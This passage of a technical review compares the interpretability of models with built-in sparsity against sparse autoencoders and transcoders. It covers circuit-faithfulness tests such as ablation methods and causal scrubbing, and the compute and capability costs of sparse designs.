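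The low scores count against the idea that sparser neurons are always clearer. ReLU sets more activations to zero than GELU, and Elhage and colleagues designed SoLU to make neurons readable, yet both did worse than GELU on both measures. Inside experts, however, ReLU raised the reconstruction score considerably. One explanation is that sparsity helps only when a layer has more neurons than it needs. If a layer has too few, making each one fire less often leaves some cases of a concept undetected. The Sparse Transformer fits this explanation, since it combines a tight cap with very wide layers.

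The gated model's score may be too low for another reason, since coverage credits only the positive half of each gated neuron.

It isn't clear how these results relate to the earlier ones. The wide dense model scored 0.53, well above MoE-X's 0.428. If the two scores were comparable, MoE-X's special design would be unnecessary. Yang and colleagues report that MoE-X beats an ordinary model with an SAE when both have the same total number of parameters, but the SAE again had only 4,096 features.

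### MoE-X on ordinary text

Yang and colleagues' language experiment is closer to a fair test of readability. They took 1,000 random units from each model. For each unit, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description, then used it to judge 100 passages that activated the unit and 100 that didn't. The activating passages were drawn equally from each tenth of the unit's activation range, so a unit couldn't score well just by being easy to describe at its strongest activations.

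The small version of MoE-X scored about the same as GPT-2 Small with an SAE, and the medium version scored higher. The small version's result is more informative. The medium model has 555 million active parameters, over four times GPT-2 Small's 124 million, and the researchers read its sixteenth layer instead of its eighth. They didn't pair an SAE with GPT-2 Medium, so the higher score could come from the larger model or the deeper layer.

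MoE-X Small is larger than GPT-2 Small, with 180 million active parameters and many more in total. It also predicts text better, with a perplexity of 19.4 on one set of web pages, compared with 22.8 for GPT-2 Small. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.) GPT-2's perplexity rises to 31.6 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. MoE-X therefore predicts better with neurons about as readable as the SAE's features, but it uses more parameters. An SAE trained on Switch would have been a fairer comparison, because Switch is the same size as MoE-X and predicts about as well.

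Other papers on built-in sparsity make weaker comparisons. Takahashi and colleagues, who capped the residual stream, describe their model's interpretability as comparable to that of SAEs, but they measured it only against dense models. The variety in meaning among a unit's strongest words fell from about 4.3 in the dense model to between 3.0 and 3.7 in the capped ones. This is evidence that the cap makes units more specific, but it doesn't show how they compare with an SAE's features. Herbst and colleagues likewise compared neurons in experts with neurons in dense models.

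### The Sparse Transformer as an answer key

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which features an SAE should find. The Sparse Transformer's neurons can serve as known features for testing SAEs, because they are mostly interpretable and each MLP layer's output is exactly a sum of eight neurons' value vectors. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well SAEs and transcoders recover these neurons.

They trained an SAE on the middle MLP layer's output and a transcoder to imitate the same layer. Both got the right number of features, 8,192, and the right number of active features, 8. For each true value vector $v_i$, the researchers found the most similar learned output vector $r_j$ and averaged the similarities:

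$$\text{recovery} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(v_i, r_j)$$

| | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery of value vectors | 0.465 | 0.709 |
| Normalised error in the layer's output | 0.038 | 0.010 |

A perfect dictionary would have a recovery of 1. Random vectors wouldn't score 0, because with 8,192 of them in 256 dimensions the closest one to any given neuron has a similarity of about 0.24. Another way to read the scores is to imagine a feature that blends several neurons equally. If two value vectors are at right angles, a feature halfway between them has a similarity of 0.71 to each. If there are four or five such vectors, the similarity is about 0.46. The average SAE result is thus about as good as a blend of four or five neurons, and the average transcoder result is about as good as a blend of two. (These are only averages, so some features may match a neuron almost perfectly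 while others match nothing.)

The transcoder did better, which is a little surprising because its task looks harder. The SAE's input is the same vector it has to rebuild, and it could have used the true value vectors as its dictionary. It didn't, but its error was still below 4%. Korznikov and colleagues argue that an SAE can learn vectors that are useful for rebuilding outputs but don't match what the layer computes. A transcoder is more constrained because its features also have to fire on the right inputs.

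The transcoder's recovery was at least 1.5 times as high as the SAE's in every version tested, and the SAE's never rose above 0.469. The versions changed the number of active features to 4 or 16 or used one of two other ways of enforcing sparsity, with three random starts each. They were run to address the concern that the transcoder had an unfair advantage, since it has the same formula as the layer it was copying.

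This is strong evidence that an SAE can have a low reconstruction error without finding a model's own units. It also supports building sparsity into models, since both tools missed much of a sparse structure that was known to be there, even with the right size and sparsity, which nobody knows for an ordinary model.

However, the test assumes that the neurons are the correct features to recover. That is reasonable for the Sparse Transformer, but an ordinary layer may have no such set of features. The test also measures how closely the learned features match the neurons, not how easy the features are to interpret. If two neurons nearly always fire together, a feature that combines them could be just as easy to describe as either neuron.

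### An automated search in a weight-sparse model

Most of the evidence about how readable models with few connections are comes from circuits that people studied by hand. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) used AI agents to look for meaningful neurons in one of Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse Python models. They had already used the same agents on SAE features in Gemma 2, a general language model from Google.

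The agents compared 1,600 short prompts in 16 categories, such as import statements and comments, and found at least one neuron for each category that responded more strongly to it than to the rest. They also found the two neurons in the first MLP layer that Gao and colleagues' circuit uses to detect double and single quotation marks. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando count this as two of four known neurons, but Gao and colleagues describe the other two as residual channels, which a search of MLP neurons couldn't have found.

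The search took under two minutes, while Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each circuit. But that day included working out how the neurons lead to the right quotation mark, which the search doesn't do.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that the neurons often separated their categories ten times as strongly as SAE features did, measured by Cohen's d, the difference between two average activations divided by their spread. A large d may just mean that the prompts in each category are very alike, which makes the spread small. If a neuron averages 5 on imports and 0 on everything else, d is 5 when the spread is 1 and 50 when the spread is 0.1. The comparison also mixes different models and texts, so it is weak evidence on whether sparse weights or SAEs produce clearer units.

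The agents then tested 14 of the neurons by describing each one and using the description to predict its response to new prompts. Average accuracy was 75%, where guessing gives 50%, and 12 of the 14 did better than chance. The accuracy had little to do with the size of d:

| Neuron's category | Cohen's d | Accuracy of description |
|---|---|---|
| Try/except blocks | 17.0 | 100% |
| Function calls | 13.4 | 94% |
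| Import statements | 36.4 | 94% |
| Comments | 72.3 | 75% |
| Class definitions | 60.6 | 69% |

The same search was less productive on Gemma 2's SAE features. For groups of related languages, it returned 571 to 3,394 candidates per group, and a language model kept 0.2% to 4% of them after checking. For Python code, the search found three features in the first layer, two in a middle layer and none in a later one. But a model trained only on Python would likely have many more neurons for Python syntax than a general model has features for it.

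These were also the best neurons for each category, not typical ones. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim give a better idea of the average part of a model. They could describe 10–15% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models. This figure may be too low, because each description had to be a short Python rule about nearby tokens. Such a rule can't express an idea like "this phrase refers to a person", so a weight with that meaning would count as unreadable. Like the agents' descriptions of neurons, the rules predict when a weight matters but not what it does.

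### SAEs with random parts

All of these comparisons assume that a high score means a unit corresponds to something the model uses. The three researchers who developed the Sparse Transformer had already questioned this assumption with other colleagues. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs do better than versions whose features are partly random.

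They began with synthetic data, in which each vector of 100 numbers was a sum of about 20 features out of 3,200. The SAEs had the same number of features and the same sparsity as the data. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance in the data. Three kinds recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so its success depends heavily on how simple the data are.

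The researchers then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. In some versions they froze the output vectors (the decoder) at random values, and in others they froze the input vectors (the encoder), which determine when each feature fires. In a "soft-frozen" decoder, each vector could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. The table shows results for one kind of SAE. The probe score is how accurately a single feature can classify texts, for example by sentiment. The editing score measures how well the features can be used to change one fact about something without changing others.

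| Version | Variance explained | Probe | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On automated interpretability, descriptions correctly sorted 90% of passages for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

This result is weaker evidence against SAEs than it sounds. The readability score depends on when a feature fires, and the soft-frozen version's encoder could still learn that. Its output vectors also weren't very random. A vector that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a real concept at right angles to that start, far above the chance level of around 0.02 in this model. Freezing the encoder is a stricter test of readability, and only about 30% of the features in that version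 scored above 0.7.

The fully trained SAEs also did better more often than the headline result suggests. They explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better on the probe in 21 and on editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measurements rather than a verdict on SAEs. They didn't test transcoders.

A more basic control is to remove everything the language model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* trained SAEs on Pythia transformers of many sizes with random weights. In many settings, the features had interpretability scores similar to those from trained transformers. One likely reason is that even a random network gives similar vectors to similar text, so a feature can respond consistently to a word or phrase without revealing anything the network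 learned.

A readability score of 0.9 for an SAE is therefore weak evidence about the model, and a gap of a few points between an SAE and a sparse model is even weaker evidence. Built-in sparse neurons have the advantage that the model certainly uses them to compute its answers, but their readability scores could be inflated in the same way. A layer with random keys and a tight cap would also have neurons that fire on small groups of similar inputs, and a language model might describe those groups quite well. Korznikov and colleagues' dense models control for training data and layer width, but not for this effect of the cap.

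### Tests without written descriptions

A low score can also be misleading, because the unit may be clear but poorly described. Paulo and Belrose's test avoids this problem by having people pick the odd one out of five passages. They were right 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time on the strongest activations. About a third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing.

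Weaker activations were harder to interpret, but not meaningless. When Paulo and Belrose used language models as judges, accuracy was up to 20% higher on the strongest tenth of activations than on the weakest. For the clearest features, accuracy stayed above 75% even on the weakest activations.

Paulo and Belrose also tested whether a feature means the same thing at every strength. In this test, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different part of its range. If the feature were a yes-or-no detector for one concept, a judge would have to guess which passage was the odd one. When four passages came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, a language model picked out the odd one 51% of the time. When four came from the weakest tenth and one from the strongest, it did no better than guessing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the features can't be both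 yes-or-no detectors and monosemantic. Some may represent an amount of something, but the uneven results don't fit a simple scale either.

SAE features therefore have some of the same trouble with weak activations as ordinary neurons and some Sparse Transformer neurons. Korznikov and colleagues' scoring test favours strong activations, so their score of 0.866 might be lower on the even sample that Yang and colleagues used.

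### A fairer test with existing models

Researchers could run a much better comparison with the 35 small models that Korznikov and colleagues have released. The dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer has about the same loss as the sparse one. Researchers could train a transcoder on the dense model's middle layer, with 8,192 features of which 8 are active, then score both those features and the sparse model's neurons in the same layer. The two would also be close in size, with about 4.2 million weights in the sparse MLP layer and about 4.7 million in the dense layer and its transcoder together.

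A transcoder would be a stronger baseline for MoE-X than the SAE it was compared with. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite earlier work in which transcoder features scored higher than SAE features on the same readability tests, and transcoders also came much closer to the answer key. MoE-X's tie with an SAE is therefore weak evidence that it would tie with a transcoder. In a comparison with a transcoder, the judge should see passages from every level of activation. Scoring both methods on untrained copies of the models would show how much of each score comes from sparsity alone.

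## Whether the explanations match what the model computes

An account of a network can be misleading even when each part is readable. For a single neuron, built-in sparsity removes one source of error, because the reader examines the model itself rather than an approximation of it. The contributions of the eight active neurons in a Sparse Transformer layer make up the layer's exact output, and a neuron's few non-zero weights in a weight-sparse model are all the connections it has. A person or a language model still has to describe the neuron, and that description can be wrong.

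A circuit is not exact in this way, because somebody has to decide what to leave out. Its weights are the model's own, but the claim that these parts carry out the behaviour and the others don't matter is a hypothesis. Gao and colleagues' pruning method searches for the smallest set of nodes that still does the task with everything else switched off. There are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000, so the search might find a set that does the task in a way the full model never does. Earlier researchers found that similar searches could get good results on vision tasks even from untrained networks with random weights.

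### Replicating the small circuits

Drori tested this possibility in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a 2026 project from the Anthropic Fellows Program. The project used four two-layer transformers trained on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. One was dense, and in the other three, between 1 in 500 and 1 in 64 weights were non-zero. Drori pruned the models on three tasks.

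| Task | Example | The model chooses between |
|---|---|---|
| Match a pronoun to a name | "when leo ran to the beach," | "he" and "she" |
| Refer back to the first of two names | "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | "him" and "her" |
| End a sentence | "why do you want that key" | "?" and "." |

The original result mostly held up. On the two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

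The circuits also seemed to make sense. In the one for question marks, an attention head attends most to the start of the sentence. The value it reads there is positive for words such as "do" and "why" and negative for pronouns. The result is therefore positive for "do you" and negative for "you do", which separates many questions from statements.

### Signs that the full model works differently

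Drori then made the first pronoun task nonsensical by changing the correct next word to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". No model would learn this from stories, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the "correct" word a probability above 95%. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The larger size of the nonsense circuit is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few, so a small circuit with a low loss isn't good evidence that the model had a mechanism for the task.

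The circuit for the real pronoun task leaves out a step the full model relies on, in which an attention head attends from the last token to the name. The circuit has no query or key nodes, so the same head attends equally to every token. It still works because the circuit's only remaining value nodes activate strongly on names and hardly at all on other tokens, so an average over all the tokens mostly reflects the name. Someone who read only the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to locate the name.

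Some nodes also changed their meaning when pruning removed their inputs:

- One node was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the full one. This may be fairly harmless, since both versions separate the same two groups.
- Another node registered the gender of the first name in the pruned model. In the full model, its activation on the last token didn't depend on the first name at all.
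- A third node detected questions in the pruned model. In the full model, its activation at the end of a sentence didn't predict whether the sentence was a question.

The last problem appeared on new prompts. For the task with two names, Drori pruned the models using only prompts where one name was male and the other female. On all such prompts, a model would be correct whether it used the pronoun that matches the first name or the one that doesn't match the second.

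| Prompt | Correct | Match the first name | Don't match the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | him | him | him |
| "when leo went to the shop, alex urged" | him | him | her |

One sparse model was right 89% of the time when the names had different genders and 81% when they had the same gender, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. Drori pruned this model 100 times from different random starts, and 77 of the circuits reached the required loss. Many of those 77 used the second rule and gave almost no probability to the correct word when both names had the same gender.

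The prompts used for pruning didn't distinguish the right rule from the wrong one, and a more varied set would probably have fixed this failure. But researchers can't always think of every rule that fits their examples. Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit did better on a test of this kind, correctly predicting mistakes that the full model made on new text. So pruning can find a circuit that the model uses, but a low loss on the original task isn't enough to show that it has.

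### How normalisation helps pruning cheat

Part of the problem is that the normalisation step just before a transformer's output rescales the residual stream, which can make a weak signal look strong, as with SoLU.

Suppose ten nodes each add 0.3 in the direction that favours the right word, and the rest of the vector has length 9 and is at right angles to that direction. The vector's total length is $\sqrt{3^2 + 9^2} \approx 9.5$. If normalisation rescales it to length 1, the part that favours the right word becomes 0.32. Suppose pruning then keeps only one of the ten nodes and shrinks the rest of the vector to length 0.4. The total length is 0.5, so normalisation raises the remaining 0.3 to 0.6. The pruned model therefore favours the right word more strongly than the full model.

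Drori found that pruning shrank the residual stream before the last normalisation. To prevent this from lowering the loss artificially, Drori reused the full model's rescaling factors in the pruned one. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. In one sparse model they did better on prompts with two names of the same gender, but in a smaller one they did worse. Drori had tuned the pruning settings separately for each model, so an unlucky choice of settings might explain the difference. Fixing the rescaling factors seems right in principle, but it doesn't make the circuits reliably faithful.

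### Whether sparse training is to blame

Drori blames the pruning method and says the results are little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. That seems right, since the nodes and weights are real parts of the model however a pruning search uses them. The obvious next step is to find a better test of faithfulness, prune with it, and check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

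The results also don't transfer directly to the original circuits. Gao and colleagues replaced the nodes outside a circuit with their average activations. Drori set them to zero because that usually produced much smaller circuits, though one commenter had generally found that averages produced smaller ones. Drori later wrote that averages might have been more faithful, although the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues also checked that the model did badly on each task without its circuit.

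Drori also listed the 20 nodes whose removal hurt a task most and counted how many were in the circuit. Every circuit examined did poorly on this check. But many of the missing nodes were active on most text and had no clear meaning, so they may just keep the activations in their normal range. A circuit without them could still correctly describe how the model does the task.

### Four ways to switch off a node

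Setting the left-out nodes to zero tests a different claim from setting them to their averages. Suppose a circuit keeps one node, which adds 2 to the score of the right word, and leaves out nodes A and B. On one text, A adds 3 to that score and B subtracts 3. Over all texts, A adds 2 and B subtracts 2 on average.

| Treatment of A and B | Score of the right word |
|---|---|
| Leave both on, as in the full model | 2 + 3 − 3 = 2 |
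| Zero ablation | 2 |
| Mean ablation | 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 |
| Random ablation: use their values from another text, such as 1 and −3 | 2 + 1 − 3 = 0 |
| Random ablation: switch off a random selection | 2, 5 or −1 |
| Adversarial ablation: switch off whatever does most harm | 2 − 3 = −1 |

The circuit looks complete under zero and mean ablation because A and B cancel out, but the other tests show that both affect the score. A search for small circuits can exploit such cancellations by choosing sets of nodes whose removal happens to leave the answer correct.

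In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) split the weight matrices of an ordinary dense four-layer model into about 10,000 active pieces. Each piece reads one direction and writes another, much as a neuron does. On the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They looked for small sets of pieces that account for this prediction, with and without an adversary that tries to disrupt it.

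| Treatment of the other pieces | Probability of "her" with 6 pieces kept | With 150 pieces kept |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off as the search chose | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Randomly switched off, fully or partly | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Switched off by an adversary | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit is easy to read. One route carries the information that "princess" is female, and the other uses "lost" to predict a pronoun. The circuit also works on "The lady lost her crown". But it is more confident than the full model, which suggests that it omits pieces that support other words. The adversary can add those pieces back while leaving out whatever normally counteracts them.

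Random ablation did not reveal this problem at all. With thousands of pieces, random changes probably tend to offset each other, while an adversary can pick changes that all push in the same direction. Braun and colleagues think the problem affects much of the earlier work on circuits, since most researchers didn't use an adversary.

An adversary can also be too strong. The full set of pieces held up fairly well against 20 rounds of adversarial adjustment, but after 160 its predictions were nothing like the model's. A commenter on Drori's work, who uses this method, explained that an adversary can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise. One remedy is to make the adversary choose a single set of nodes to switch off for a whole batch of texts. The figure of 150 pieces depends partly on how strong the adversary is, and nobody has settled how strong it should be.

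### Causal scrubbing

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test and say that full confidence in their circuits would require some version of causal scrubbing. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research developed this method in 2022. It tests an explanation by making every swap of activations that should be harmless if the explanation is right.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of a model that receives three numbers and has to say whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The explanation to be tested is that node A checks the first number, node B checks the second, node D combines the two answers, and node C doesn't matter. It allows two kinds of swap:

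1. Activations with the same meaning are interchangeable. On the input (5, 6, 7), A's activation can be replaced with the one it has on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both.
2. Activations that don't matter can come from anywhere. C can take the value it has on any other input.

The procedure works back from the output, randomly making as many of these swaps as it can. If the model then does worse, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. Redwood Research says some wrong explanations can also pass this test.

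Replacing a node's activation with a real one from another input avoids a problem with using zeros or averages. The claim being tested is usually that the node carries no information relevant to the task, not that the model could do without its output. If a node's value is always around 5, it carries no information, but later nodes may depend on it, and setting it to zero would disrupt them. A value from another input stays in the normal range but is unrelated to the current text.

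Gao and colleagues' circuits don't fully pass either part. They fail the first on tasks where the exact strength of an activation matters. The second is stricter than mean ablation, and the researchers found it much harder to satisfy in early experiments.

They argue that the loss from using averages is "not so bad". Averages may push a model into unusual states, but these should hurt its performance more often than help, so mean ablation would tend to make circuits look larger than they are. This argument is reasonable for a circuit chosen in advance, but weaker for a search that tries many sets of nodes and keeps the best, because the search will favour the rare sets where the unusual state helps. Drori's nonsense task shows how much such a search can exploit these states when nodes are set to zero, and someone could run the same test with averages.

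Gao and colleagues also had a good reason not to use a common alternative, swapping activations only between two nearly identical prompts. In one version of the task about a variable's type, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the swap changes nothing about the name and the test would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name.

### One weight at a time

Another way to avoid the problem is to study single weights instead of searching for a circuit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim switched off single weights, left the rest of the model running, and tried to describe where each weight mattered across the full range of text, not just in one task.

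For each weight, they found the positions where deleting it changed the model's predictions most. A language model read the surrounding text and wrote up to 100 short Python rules, each meant to pick out those positions. To score a rule $f$, they deleted the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applied:

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{deleted} - L_0}$$

Here $L_0$ is the normal loss, $L_{deleted}$ is the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ is the loss when the weight is kept only where the rule applies. The inverse is the same calculation as recovery, but with the weight kept only where the rule does *not* apply. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and a weight counted as interpretable if its best rule scored at least 0.75. A rule could apply to at most half of all positions, because one that applied everywhere would get a perfect score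 without explaining anything.

For example, suppose deleting a weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0004. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.0001, and restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply lowers the loss to 2.0003. Recovery is 0.75 and the inverse is 0.25, so the rule just passes. A rule that picked half the positions at random would score about 0.5.

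They applied this to one of Gao and colleagues' Python models, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's project, and the ordinary dense model Pythia 70M. The table gives the share of non-zero weights that passed.

| Model | Same text the rule came from | New text | Ten more samples of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
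| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

A weight passed in the last column only if its average score was clearly above what noise could produce. The gap grows as the test gets stricter. The share for Drori's sparse model is 1.6 times the dense model's in the first column and over six times in the last. An earlier abstract of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reported 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the middle column.

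Part of the growth probably comes from noise. Single weights in the dense models have smaller effects, which are harder to measure, so they are less likely to pass a strict test even if they have a clear role. Drori's two models also differ in width, not just sparsity. The direction of the result still seems reliable, because the order of the four models stayed the same with every language model and passing score the researchers tried. But the percentages changed by up to 30 points depending on the language model.

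The scores also depend on what the rules can express. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When rules could also use the previous eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83.

The study also supports part of that circuit. On ordinary Python code, the best rules for the weights connecting its two quotation-mark neurons to their input channels were about the right kind of quotation mark and scored 0.99 and 0.98. This result didn't involve a task-specific search, so it is good evidence that this part of the circuit is real, though it doesn't test the attention head.

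Looking at single weights can also correct a description of a neuron. One neuron in Drori's sparse model fires on verbs such as "whispered" and "announced". Some of its input weights respond to those verbs, but others lower its activation on "thought" and "believed", or respond to commas and full stops. The label "speech verbs" accurately describes when the neuron fires, but it leaves out most of how the neuron distinguishes those verbs from similar ones.

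### Errors in dictionaries and in neuron circuits

SAEs and transcoders have a different weakness, which is that they only approximate the model. Some of their error shows up as worse predictions when they replace part of the model. Braun and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million features trained on one layer of GPT-4. With the SAE in place, the model predicted text only as well as it had after 10% of its training, so users can clearly see that the features leave something out. A model whose own neurons are readable has no such loss, because no part of it has to be replaced.

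A small error doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation either. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests this on a tiny network with known weights. Its four inputs, $a$ to $d$, are each +1 or −1, and it computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ *and* $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer compares each pair, and the second combines the two answers.

A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's outputs perfectly for all 16 possible inputs, but none of its second-layer features fired. It had learned a list of answers in the first layer and wrote the final result directly from there. The sparsity penalty encourages this because a feature that is already active can write to later layers with little added penalty. Someone who trusted the transcoder would think the network did everything in one step, and no test of the transcoder's outputs could reveal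 the mistake. A separate transcoder for each layer can't bypass the second layer this way.

Circuits made of an ordinary model's neurons, like those of Arora and colleagues, also avoid the replacement error, but they still depend on which neurons someone chooses to keep. Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer instead of searching for the set with the lowest loss, which should make them less likely to find a circuit that the model doesn't use. Drori expects circuits chosen this way to be more faithful for this reason, but says someone should check. The commenter who proposed adversarial ablation suspects that recent work on neurons has the same problem as pruning, but hasn't tested this.

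## What built-in sparsity costs in compute and capability

We can explain a model with readable neurons without making an approximate copy of it, but someone has to train the model, and it has to predict text well enough to be worth using. The added requirements depend on the kind of sparsity. Weight sparsity multiplies the computation by hundreds, while activation sparsity mostly requires wider layers. Expert sparsity requires more memory but adds much less computation per token.

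### Why chips gain so little from zero weights

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. This is surprising because zero weights contribute nothing, so a program could skip them. If only 1 weight in 1,000 were nonzero, this would avoid 99.9% of the multiplications.

Graphics chips (GPUs) are bad at skipping zero weights. They do most of their arithmetic in tensor cores, which multiply solid blocks of numbers, up to 128 by 256 at a time. Weight-sparse training leaves the nonzero weights scattered, so a block of that size would contain about 33 of them and over 32,700 zeros, and the chip would still have to load and multiply the whole block.

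The chip's general-purpose cores can handle weights one at a time, but they are much slower. On Nvidia's H100, the tensor cores can do about 989 trillion operations per second and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Avoiding the tensor cores therefore cuts peak speed by a factor of about 16, and fetching numbers from scattered places in memory slows the chip further. Gao and colleagues found that the general-purpose cores were faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were non-zero. The survey *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) also describes programs for scattered zeros as very inefficient, because of memory bottlenecks and unevenly divided work.

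If every group of four numbers contains at least two zeros, Nvidia's tensor cores can skip them. This can at most double the speed, and Gao and colleagues generally gained less.

Training is even harder to speed up, because AdamW updates every weight, including the zeros, and stores running averages for all of them. Discarding most of these averages made the models noticeably worse. Gao and colleagues think more engineering could solve many of these problems. But they argue that even a chip designed for sparse models couldn't match dense hardware, because it would need extra space for the wiring that carries each weight to the right place.

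### The tradeoff between loss and clarity

Removing weights makes a model easier to interpret but raises its loss, while widening the model without adding non-zero weights improves both interpretability and loss. Gao and colleagues point out that the positions of the non-zero weights also carry information. With $L_0$ non-zero weights among $N$ possible positions, the amount of information is roughly proportional to $L_0 \log N$.

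For example, specifying which of 100 million possible positions hold a model's 1 million nonzero weights takes about 8 bits per weight. With a billion possible positions, it takes about 11.4 bits. If the chip processes zeros like any other number, the larger model needs about ten times the computation for about 3 more bits per weight. Bits are only a rough guide to ability, but the example shows why improving the tradeoff by making models wider takes so much computation.

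Built-in sparsity has not yet kept models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Even GPT-2 Small, from 2019, has 124 million weights.

Leaving some parts of a model dense can reduce the loss of capability. Drori's models have a sparse core and a dense output layer, which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say recovers more capability than making everything sparse. Gao and colleagues also want to try weight-sparse mixtures of experts, which would use only some of their weights on each token.

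### How much wider a capped layer has to be

For activation sparsity, Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to the losses of their 35 small models:

$$\text{loss} = 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015}$$

$M$ is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256, the size of the residual stream, and $K$ is the number of neurons allowed to fire. Keeping the loss the same with a smaller $K$ requires a larger $M$. The ratio of the exponents, 0.015/0.038, is about 0.4, so cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 requires $8^{0.4}$, or about 2.3, times the width. Using the ends of the exponents' 95% intervals gives a range of 1.9 to 3 for this factor.

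Korznikov and colleagues conclude that moderate widening can make up for strong sparsity, but the factor of 2.3 compares two models that both cap the number of active neurons. A comparison with a dense model is more relevant to someone choosing between an ordinary model and a readable one. Their main model, with $M = 32$ and $K = 8$, is eight times as wide as the dense model with about the same loss, which has $M = 4$. The formula gives a similar factor of about 6.8 if the dense layer is counted as having $K = 1{,}024$, which makes the reduction in $K$ 128-fold. Counting only the dense neurons that ReLU leaves active would give a smaller factor.

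The sparse layer is eight times as wide as the dense layer but could require only about four times as much computation. The dense layer does about 524,000 multiplications per token, half to compute its neurons' activations and half to add up their value vectors. The sparse layer does 2.1 million to compute its activations but only 2,048 to add up eight value vectors, provided the software skips the rest.

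Dead neurons also make widening less effective. At $K = 8$, 3.5% of neurons are dead in layers of 8,192, but 22.9% are dead in layers of 16,384, the widest the researchers trained. Doubling the width therefore adds only about 4,700 working neurons. Raising $K$ to 16 at the larger width still leaves 15.7% of neurons dead.

The formula fits well, with an $R^2$ of 0.944, but small errors in loss correspond to large errors in width. It predicts a loss of 1.44 for the main model, whose actual loss is 1.466. Since doubling the width lowers the loss by only 2.6%, this gap is equivalent to a factor of about 1.6 in width.

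Using the formula outside the range of the experiments is therefore risky, since they covered only small models trained on children's stories. The formula also has no lower limit, so it predicts that the loss approaches zero as layers widen, which is impossible because no model can predict text perfectly. It is a reasonable guide for $K$ between 8 and 64 in models like these, but it gives little idea of how much a cap would raise the loss in a large model trained on web text.

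### Activation sparsity in billion-parameter models

Better evidence about large models comes from research aimed at speed rather than readable neurons. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained gated models with up to billions of parameters, using ReLU for the gates and a mild penalty on the sum of the activations. Over 99% of activations became zero, with a negligible effect on benchmark results.

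They also wrote GPU programs that pack the non-zero activations together as the chip calculates each block. With these programs, the models ran up to 20.5% faster and trained up to 21.9% faster. The gain is modest partly because the layer still has to compute every gate to determine which neurons are off, and computing the gates is about a third of its work.

So a model can have high activation sparsity, at least on average, without needing much more compute or losing much capability. But the number of active neurons varied greatly between tokens, and during training the maximum was often orders of magnitude above the average. A TopK cap would prevent tokens from activating that many neurons, which might raise the loss. Cetin and colleagues didn't test whether the neurons were interpretable. Yang and colleagues had tried the same kind of penalty on their chess models and found it hard to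 tune and ineffective at reducing the number of active neurons, so the method may not work equally well for all models.

### What MoE-X gives up

Yang and colleagues measured how much expert sparsity worsens a model's predictions of ordinary text. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) on four text collections.

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | OpenWebText | LAMBADA | WikiText-103 | WikiText-2 |
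|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
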